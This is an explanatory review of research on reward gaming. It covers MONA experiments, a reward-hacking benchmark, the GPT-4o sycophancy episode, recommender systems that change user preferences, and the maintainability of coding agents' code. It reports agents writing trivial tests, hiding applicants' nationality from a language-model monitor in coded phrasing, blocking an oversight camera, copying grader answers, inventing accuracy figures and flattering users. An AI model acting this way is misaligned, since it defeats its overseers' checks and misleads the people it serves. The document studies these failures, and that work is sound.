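Two of the three main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same rewards. Only the ordinary agent's first step received credit for the second step's reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of the optimization horizon.

The first task was the one in the example above, with ten tests per problem and a penalty for long programs. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, for example, every test used a list already in order, and the agent's program returned the list unchanged. On the same problem, the MONA agent wrote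 a program that sorted the list.

The ordinary agent, which gamed, earned more reward in training, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Someone who saw only the training reward would have preferred that agent.

The length penalty probably increased the contrast. Returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which raised the reward by 0.016. The penalty also discouraged a form of single-step gaming in which the program lists the expected answer to each test. According to the blog post, the agent sometimes did this, but the programs were too long for it to be the best strategy. MONA might look less effective in a task without such a penalty.

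In the second task, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in all of them. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. Another language model monitored the summaries and penalized any reference to nationality.

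The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal an applicant's nationality through subtle differences in how it described similar facts. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed near 0.4.

The monitor failed to catch the gaming, but it probably didn't cause the apparent switch from open mentions of nationality to disguised ones. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the result was almost identical. They suspect that the model's earlier safety training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality.

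A longer horizon doesn't always produce gaming. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each valued the item more in half of the auctions, so they could have taken turns winning at very low prices. Agents trained across the whole series sometimes tried to coordinate but ended up bidding against each other, like agents trained on one auction at a time. Farquhar and colleagues blame problems with the training setup and call the result inconclusive. Still, an agent has to discover a multi-step plan and learn to carry it out before the incentive to game matters.

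### The blocked camera

The third experiment allowed much longer plans, though in a far simpler world. An agent on a grid of 16 squares earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for other steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent can game this by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

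If the honest plan takes six steps and the blocking plan takes 20, the honest plan earns about 0.95 and the blocking plan about 1.8. An agent that counts rewards over the full 50 steps therefore does better by blocking the camera, while one that counts only ten steps has no reason to start the longer plan because it gets no credit for the second box.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from one step to 50. They defined approval as each position's value to an agent that behaves as intended. When approval was accurate, the agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. As the horizon grew, there were more starting positions from which the agent blocked the camera.

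The horizon at which gaming begins depends on how many steps the gaming takes. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before gaming appeared. Outside an experiment, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest gaming plan takes and would have to guess conservatively.

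The horizon can also be too short. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without gaming. But less accurate approval raises the minimum useful horizon, while the length of the gaming plan still limits the maximum, so a developer with a poor overseer has a narrower range of horizons to choose from.

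The contrast was just as clear when a neural network learned the task by trial and error. In data from those runs, analyzed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the ordinary agent ended up gaming 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never gamed and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the behavior, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

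### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test whether an evaluator who can simulate what happens next is better at approving actions than one who has to guess. They changed only where the approval for the summary came from. A frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, read each summary and made a loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. This is called a rollout, because it plays the task forward from the present action.

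The agent still received no credit for its own later decision, so its training was as short-sighted as before. Yet it quickly learned to slant its summaries in ways that led the frozen model to decide by nationality. Changing applicants' nationality again changed the results. This didn't happen when a language model judged the summary without seeing a loan decision.

The rollout brought multi-step gaming back because it made the first step's reward cover the whole two-step plan. The agent now gained by steering the frozen model's decision rather than by setting up its own later one. Shortening the optimization horizon has little effect if the first step's reward already includes the outcome of the last step.

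Another test suggests that the ordinary agent started out in much the same way. Farquhar and colleagues gave its summaries to a frozen model and compared that model's scores with the agent's. Early in training the agent scored only slightly better, so its slanted summaries worked on a reader that had never learned to interpret them. Later the agent made much better decisions than the frozen model, which suggests that it had learned to read its own signals.

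Farquhar and colleagues present the rollout result as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback, which Liang and colleagues tested in their shopping experiment, can fail. They acknowledge that MONA has the opposite weakness. It cannot stop sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, because a flattering answer earns its high rating in a single step. Removing credit for later steps doesn't change that rating. MONA would also reward the false claim about the television if the overseer believed it.

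The loan experiment shows that outcome-based approval can restore multi-step gaming, but its outcome score was flawed because it rewarded decisions that followed nationality. If the score had penalized unfair decisions, the rollout would have penalized slanted summaries too. In the shopping experiment, the simulated outcome was much closer to what the customer wanted, and hindsight improved the advice. The choice between the two methods therefore depends largely on whether the evaluator can more reliably measure outcomes or predict which actions are useful.

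Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight approval for future systems whose plans people can't understand. To deal with single-step gaming, they would combine it with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves. They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The order comes from reasoning about incentives and is mostly untested apart from the loan rollout.

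| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects useful actions that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| The overseer judges how useful the action looks if the agent continues | Misses benefits that the overseer doesn't understand |
| A prediction market or research team forecasts the result | Forecasters may expect a high score without mentioning that it would come from gaming |
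| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a gaming plan |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Rewards any gaming that works in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Is the same as ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method, and the loan rollout is an example of the fourth. The simulated purchases in the shopping experiment also seem closest to the fourth, because the customer, not the assistant, takes the next step.

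### What a short horizon gives up

MONA also makes an AI less likely to learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert players first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go, nobody has to worry that such a move is gaming, because winning is exactly what the designers want. In most other work, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit the scoring, and MONA discourages both.

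The size of this loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the next position under the best possible play, the MONA agent also plays optimally. If approval equals the value of that position when an expert takes over, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose there are three possible moves, after which an expert would go on to score 5, 6 or 8, but the expert tends to choose the move that leads to 6. The agent chooses the move that leads to 8, so it can outperform the expert who supplies the approval, as long as the expert judges positions accurately.

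Accurate approval is hard to produce. Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera task with simple models trained on examples to predict intended behavior and gaming. The best run showed no gaming, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to game it. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. We can't yet tell from these results whether learned approval is safe or just too weak to teach the agent anything.

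In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still notice most gaming and correct the reward, and that MONA's benefits didn't justify the lost performance. They made an exception where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

Richard Ngo's *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020) raises a different concern, that a model trained one step at a time may still plan ahead. A capable model might have its own goals, reason about them while it works, and choose an action that commits it to a longer plan, even though training never rewarded it for doing so. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern, though they don't think it is bound to happen. Their theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem covers the incentives that training creates and not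 every goal a model might end up with.

Gaming can also arise by accident, if each action in a harmful plan happens to look good to the overseer. A longer horizon also doesn't always give a better score. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, because it takes the better path by luck, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The horizon therefore gives only rough control over the balance between safety and performance.

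The developer also has to decide what counts as one step. If a coding agent's step is a whole week of work, MONA allows any gaming the agent can fit into that week. If a step is a single command, the overseer has far more actions to judge, and it may be hard to tell what each one is for.

### Shortcuts in longer tasks

Farquhar and colleagues used tasks in which they expected gaming, and their language models took only two steps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on more realistic work, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could use a command line and had to complete chains of up to seven steps, in which later steps needed results from earlier ones. In one case of gaming, a model copied the answers from a file meant for the grader. In another, a model invented plausible accuracy figures for a prediction program it had never trained.

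Gaming was rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, and rose sharply at five, to an average of 8.1%. It then leveled off or fell slightly. Thaman attributes the sharp rise to hidden data, which the grader first uses to check work at the fifth step. In the first four steps, a model can check its own results, for example by counting records. From the fifth step on, it can't check whether honest work will pass, so it may be more likely to take a shortcut.

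If that is right, the cause is partly the kind of step rather than the number of steps. A test with the hidden check at step two would help separate the two causes. The size of the jump is also uncertain because the sample is small. Each model attempted five chains of each length, or 65 per length across all the models, so a rate of 8.1% is only about five chains.

Chain length is also different from the optimization horizon, because the models had finished training before the test. The benchmark's closest evidence on training comes from two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained further mainly by imitating examples gamed in 0.6% of cases, and the one trained further by reinforcement learning gamed in 13.9%. All of their later training differed, so the gap can't be attributed to a longer horizon.

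Harder tasks had a clearer effect. Thaman made the tasks harder to solve honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged. The typical successful honest attempt then needed 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the gaming rate rose for all 13 models. Two Claude models that had never gamed on the standard tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on the harder ones, although increases that small could be due to chance for any single model.

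Closing off the shortcuts greatly reduced gaming without any change to the horizon. Thaman restricted which files the models could read, protected the grading code, checked each step and randomized intermediate results. Gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This supports the earlier advice to try monitoring and fixing the environment before accepting MONA's drawbacks. But Thaman's detection rules cover only known kinds of gaming, so some of the fall could come from models switching to kinds the rules miss. A manual check of 50 attempts the rules had not flagged found no gaming, which is reassuring for these models but less so for more capable ones.

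Long tasks also give an agent time to find a shortcut and reuse it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games so that a program could detect their use. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with memory of the earlier games and the answer in a hidden file. Three models used this shortcut, often only after several games. Once a model had read the file, it almost always did so in later games.

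Roth and colleagues call this behavior "addictive", but memory may be enough to explain it. Once a model knows where the answer is, it doesn't have to search again. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding the file in any game, and uses it in that game and every later game it remembers it. Over ten games, it would cheat in an average of 0.5 games without memory and about 2.4 with memory, even if it was no more inclined to look for shortcuts.

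Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding such shortcuts in single games reduced their use but didn't end it. Clearing a model's memory between games would stop it from reusing a shortcut it had found, but would also erase anything useful it had learned from playing honestly.

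## Months of user feedback and the incentive to change the user

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. MONA does not solve this problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that praised users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

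### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behavior looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared a small group of users who had the new model with users of the old one. Based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, the small group seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts.

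OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Its fuller account a few days later put more emphasis on missing tests. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let more users try models early, and block a release over problems such as deception even if the A/B tests looked good.

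The flattery became obvious after about two days of general use, so a short observation window was probably not the main problem. OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy or trust its testers. A longer window matters more for harms that users are slow to notice.

### Ratings now and judgments later

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harms in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

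They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had actually acted against their values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. This is partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Users who had actually adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, which is more informative. Most of them kept those beliefs, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships. A later rating would have caught the regretted messages but probably not the false beliefs.

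These ratings do not prove that the risky behavior caused people's approval, because users chose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Experiments give some support for a causal link. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated their satisfaction with a deliberately objective assistant at 3.76 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and also trusted it less. The ordinary version also scored higher than the two flattering versions, so people may dislike bluntness more than they like flattery.

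### Trials that lasted several weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems, such as whether to end a friendship.

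People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood after each conversation than people who used the neutral one, and found the conversations more helpful. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. A developer who collected ratings of the chatbot for all three weeks would have missed this, because it appeared only when researchers asked about other people.

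The difference is small, and it was not a primary outcome of the trial. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so the average effect in everyday use may be smaller.

In another trial, the appeal of chatbots that sought a relationship with the user faded over four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make it more or less likely to seek such a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the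 relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings from a single conversation therefore overestimated how much people would like the relationship-seeking versions after a month.

The relationship-seeking versions also made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Whether these versions look better after a month therefore depends on what the developer measures. They do slightly better on how engaging they are and clearly better on whether users want more, but show no detectable gain in users' emotional or social health.

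Time spent is also a poor guide to benefit. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, even after accounting for their starting levels. But the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topics, not the time people spent, so heavy use may be a result of these problems rather than their cause. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

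Other trials found little effect in either direction. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily chats with the companion app Replika to daily word games over three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in such a trial, with 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that this study found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

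### How longer experiments led Google to show fewer ads

In Google's advertising experiments, measuring over a longer period led to a better decision. Showing more ads beside search results raises revenue at first. But Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) warn in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the effect seen during an experiment may not predict the final effect, after users have changed their behavior in response. One such change is that users become less inclined to interact with ads, which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call ads blindness in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

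Suppose Google shows 20% more ads, and the extra ones are worse, so the click rate falls by 10%. Revenue rises by 8%, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Over the following months users learn to expect poor ads, and the click rate falls by another 15%. Revenue is now 8% lower than before the extra ads. Google would see a gain in a two-week test but a loss in a six-month test.

To measure what users have learned, an experimenter can show a random group more ads for several months and then show everyone the same ads. If the group that saw more ads still clicks on ads less often, its habits must have changed. According to the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Google found that showing fewer ads earned less in the short term but more in the long term, and it cut advertising on mobile devices by half.

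The longer window worked because the harm eventually reduced Google's own revenue as users adapted, and random assignment let Google trace the loss to its cause. If extra ads had instead taught people to click more, the same experiment would have supported showing more ads, whether or not they were good for anyone.

Other platforms have studied the same trade-off. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to measure how the number of ads affects members' behavior over time. But users do not always react strongly enough to restrain a company. In a Facebook experiment with 1,810 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that hiding 82% of ads increased time on the platform by only 6%.

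### From measuring the long run to training on it

Google used long experiments to decide how many ads to show. Developers of recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or news for each user, increasingly use reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement, according to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). This lengthens the optimization horizon as well as the observation window, so a recommendation also gets credit for later clicks that come from a change in the user.

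Suppose a news app has a user with broad tastes, who rates a month of well-chosen articles 6 out of 10. The app could instead fill the feed with articles about one bitter political dispute. The user dislikes these articles at first and rates the first month 3, but becomes absorbed in the dispute and rates every later month 9, because the app can always find another article about it. With their original tastes, the user would still have rated those later months 3.

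| Months that training counts | Total rating if the app serves the original tastes | Total rating if it changes them | Value of the changed feed by the original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 9 |
| 12 | 72 | 102 | 36 |

Training favors serving the user if it counts only one month of feedback, and changing the user if it counts three months or more. The advantage of changing the user grows with the horizon. If training instead counts all future months with a discount factor, it favors changing the user whenever that factor is above 0.5 per month.

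A system can also raise its average rating by changing who its users are. If half of them rate the app 8 and half rate it 4, the average is 6. Driving away the dissatisfied half raises it to 8 without improving anything for those who stay. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) credit Krueger and colleagues with pointing out that a system can attract people who are easier to please or change the people already there.

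### Two simulations

Carroll and colleagues tested the incentive to change users on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users whose tastes lay in certain directions chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. They then trained two recommenders, one that counted only immediate engagement and one that counted engagement over a long horizon.

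The researchers scored each recommender's choices by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained versions whose reward included all three scores, which penalized moving users away from their initial or natural preferences.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
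|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement but did worse on the other two scores. It moved users to a part of the circle where they were easy to engage, and its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

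Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political news recommender. It chose 30 articles in a row for each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, an effect that some studies of social media have found. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one.

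For left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the run learning what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users and simply served centrists, whom it could not polarize.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Eight right-wing articles get about 2.4 fewer clicks than eight left-wing ones. If they raised the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40% to the simulation's maximum of 75%, the next 15 left-wing articles would get about 5.3 extra clicks. If training counted only the first eight articles, this would never be worthwhile.

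In practice, the polarizing strategy earned only slightly more than a simple rule that tried sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one. Yet training runs repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy, so a developer can't assume that training will produce the harmless option when it scores almost as well.

Both simulations show that the incentive can shape what a system learns. They are weak evidence of how often this happens with real users, because the researchers built in a way for the system to gain by changing people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice. The chatbot trials don't measure it either, since none of them trained a chatbot on months of users' reactions.

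### Why a later rating cannot reveal a changed rater

After a year, the news app's user rates the feed 9, up from 6. Let x be the articles about the dispute and y the articles the app would otherwise have shown. Write u₀ for the user's original tastes and u₁ for the later ones. The change in the rating is then

$$u_1(x)-u_0(y)=\big[u_1(x)-u_0(x)\big]+\big[u_0(x)-u_0(y)\big]$$

The first bracket, 9 − 3 = 6, is the change due to the user's new tastes. The second, 3 − 6 = −3, is the change in the quality of the articles, judged by the user's original tastes. The developer sees only the total, an improvement of 3. Waiting longer does not separate the two parts. Asking whether the user regrets anything doesn't either, because the user's answer reflects the new tastes.

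Simulated hindsight avoided this problem in the shopping experiment because the customer's needs stayed the same. A customer who needed an 8K television still needed one after the purchase, so a later rating corrected a false belief. Over months of use, what people want can change too. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people ordinarily preferred friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. If a developer asked these people which source of advice they preferred, their answers would partly reflect the chatbot's influence.

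Changing a user's tastes is not necessarily harmful. A music app that gradually introduces someone to jazz could produce exactly the same numbers as the news app, and most people would be glad of the change. Deciding which changes are acceptable therefore requires more than the user's original tastes, and it takes a judgment that ratings don't provide.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to shorten the optimization horizon, as MONA does. This removes the reward for accepting a month of poor feedback in order to change the user. But in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, even the short-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes.

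The long-horizon recommender with their penalty scored highest by both initial and natural preferences, which suggests that a long horizon is useful if the reward counts the right things. But its engagement was 30% lower than without the penalty, and lower than the ordinary short-sighted recommender's. A company paid by the click would have to accept that loss. The standard of natural preferences is also debatable, since a random feed is hardly a natural way to form tastes. And the penalty would discourage the jazz app as well.

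With real users, a developer would also have to estimate preferences from behavior. When Carroll and colleagues did this, their estimates ranked the long-horizon recommenders correctly but overrated the harmful one. Its estimated score under users' initial preferences was 1.28, while its true score was −0.08. Training with the penalty still worked nearly as well on estimated users as on the true ones. Real people's preferences are more complicated than directions on a circle, so the errors would probably be larger.

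Kasirzadeh and Evans consider fixes that other researchers devised for reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that computes its reward. Most of these fixes don't apply to a recommender that polarizes its users, because it doesn't alter its reward function and is rewarded for real clicks by people it has changed. Those fixes also require that the system's observations reveal nothing about the thing it might tamper with, but a recommender has to learn users' interests from their clicks.

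One fix that could carry over in principle is for the developer to model the user's preferences at the start and reward the system for what that model predicts the user would like. In the news example, the disputed articles would then earn 3 a month forever, and the app would gain nothing by changing the user. But someone who took up politics independently would keep getting recommendations based on their old preferences. Updating the model from clicks would solve this but bring back the incentive to change the user.

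Kasirzadeh and Evans instead suggest using separate models to represent the interests of users, content creators and society. Only the model for users would avoid reinforcement learning. They have not tested this, and a model that plans on behalf of creators might still have an incentive to change the audience.

Letting users choose their chatbot is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

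OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction should help with disappointments that users eventually recognize, such as bad advice about a purchase. Whether it also rewards changing users depends on how the company applies it. Using months of data to choose between two finished models creates little incentive to change people, although it could still favor a model that happens to do so. Training a model to maximize satisfaction months later would reward every answer that makes users easier to please.

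The safest use of long-run data is probably to compare users with people the product has not affected. Facebook keeps a holdout group that it shields from its experiments, and *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* used that group for a nine-year experiment on advertising. A chatbot company could similarly give a random group a plainer version for a year, then switch both groups to the same version and compare their ratings. Any remaining difference would reveal a change in the raters, as it does for ads blindness. The company could also ask both groups about sleep, friendships and money, which have nothing to do with how much they like the chatbot. If it then trained the model on those answers, they would become proxies too, and training would reward the model for changing how people describe their lives.

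## Coding agents: tests passed now and maintenance costs later

Software development is the use of AI that most resembles real earnings management. A coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs on its own, can pass every test today and leave code that is harder to change next month, much as a company can raise this year's profit by canceling research that later products depend on. In both cases the measurement is accurate, but it doesn't cover the harm to later work.

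### Why a test suite is a short observation window

Maintainability is how easily people or agents can change and extend a program later. Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra work that a quick fix causes later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches source code. At first it only has to search Python files. Later it must also handle JavaScript and C++, then search by the structure of the code, and finally support three more languages. An agent that writes rules for Python throughout the program can pass the first tests as easily as one that builds a general way to add languages, and the difference appears only when the program has to handle a second language.

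A test suite is a set of small checks that run the program and compare its output with the right answer. The checks cover behavior that someone wanted when they wrote them, so they reveal almost nothing about maintenance costs that depend on future requirements. Rerunning old tests after each change, known as regression testing, shows damage to existing features but not how hard the next feature will be to add.

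Researchers can save a program at any point and give a coding agent the same later task twice, once starting from its own earlier work and once from someone else's. This is an advantage over studying companies, because no one can rerun a company's history with a canceled research project restored.

### Agents that extend their own code

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 programming problems with three to eight stages each, 196 stages in all. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the internal design and work with that choice in later stages.

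They measured two kinds of decline in the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. Each function f gets a mass

$$\text{mass}(f)=CC(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where CC, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the mass of all functions with CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function of complexity 30 with 100 lines and ten functions of complexity 4 with 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 300 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 300/500, or 0.6.

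None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, old and new, at 14.8% of stages. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of stages, so at almost half of those stages the program failed a test from an earlier one. Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, a function grew from 38 lines to 240 as the agent kept adding cases to it.

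For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. Erosion rose about five times faster per stage in the agents' code than between sampled versions of a typical human project. The comparison of rates is rough because a stage adds a whole feature to a small new program, while the human samples come from the histories of existing projects, some of them very large.

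These measures describe the code but not the cost of changing it. The average cost of a stage rose 2.2 times from the first to the last, but the programs also grew, which might have made even well-designed ones more expensive to extend. A direct test has to keep the later task the same and vary only the code the agent starts from.

### The same task from human code and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues built such a test, CodeThread, from 1,377 existing benchmark tasks (*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, 2026). For each task, they removed the contents of the relevant functions and asked an agent to restore them. They kept a restored version only if it passed the tests for the old behavior and did not already solve the original task. The agent then attempted that task twice, once on the restored code and once on the developers' code. The table shows the change in its success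 rate, in percentage points, when it worked on agent code instead of the developers' code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but some rows are weak evidence. The FeatBench row covers only 16 tasks, so one task changes the result by about six points, and each difference in the Multilingual row comes from a single task. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks often involve several files. The average drop across models was 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganizing code) and 4.1 points for bug fixes.

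Patel and colleagues then looked at cases in which the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. Standard measures of the restored code's complexity and length did not predict which starting point would lead to success. Whether the agent had changed how the code handled bad input or errors was a better predictor. For example, the agent's code might return an empty value where the developers' code would have raised an error. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high. The old tests had not covered these differences. But a language model that reviewed the failures traced only about a fifth of them to such a change, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

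*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of three consecutive changes. The study took 100 sequences from the histories of 50 Python projects and ran five coding systems, each with two models. Agents attempted the second and third changes in each sequence separately from two starting points, the developers' earlier work and the agent's own. The table counts a change as a success only if the new task works and all earlier tests still pass.

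| Starting point of the agent's own history | Later changes | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already failed an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9% figure overstates the difficulty, because nobody asked the agent to repair the old failures and it could not see the tests. On the new task alone, agents succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often when they inherited a failure than when they started from the developers' code. Across all cases the drop was 5.6 points, growing from 4.0 at the second change to 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the later gap.

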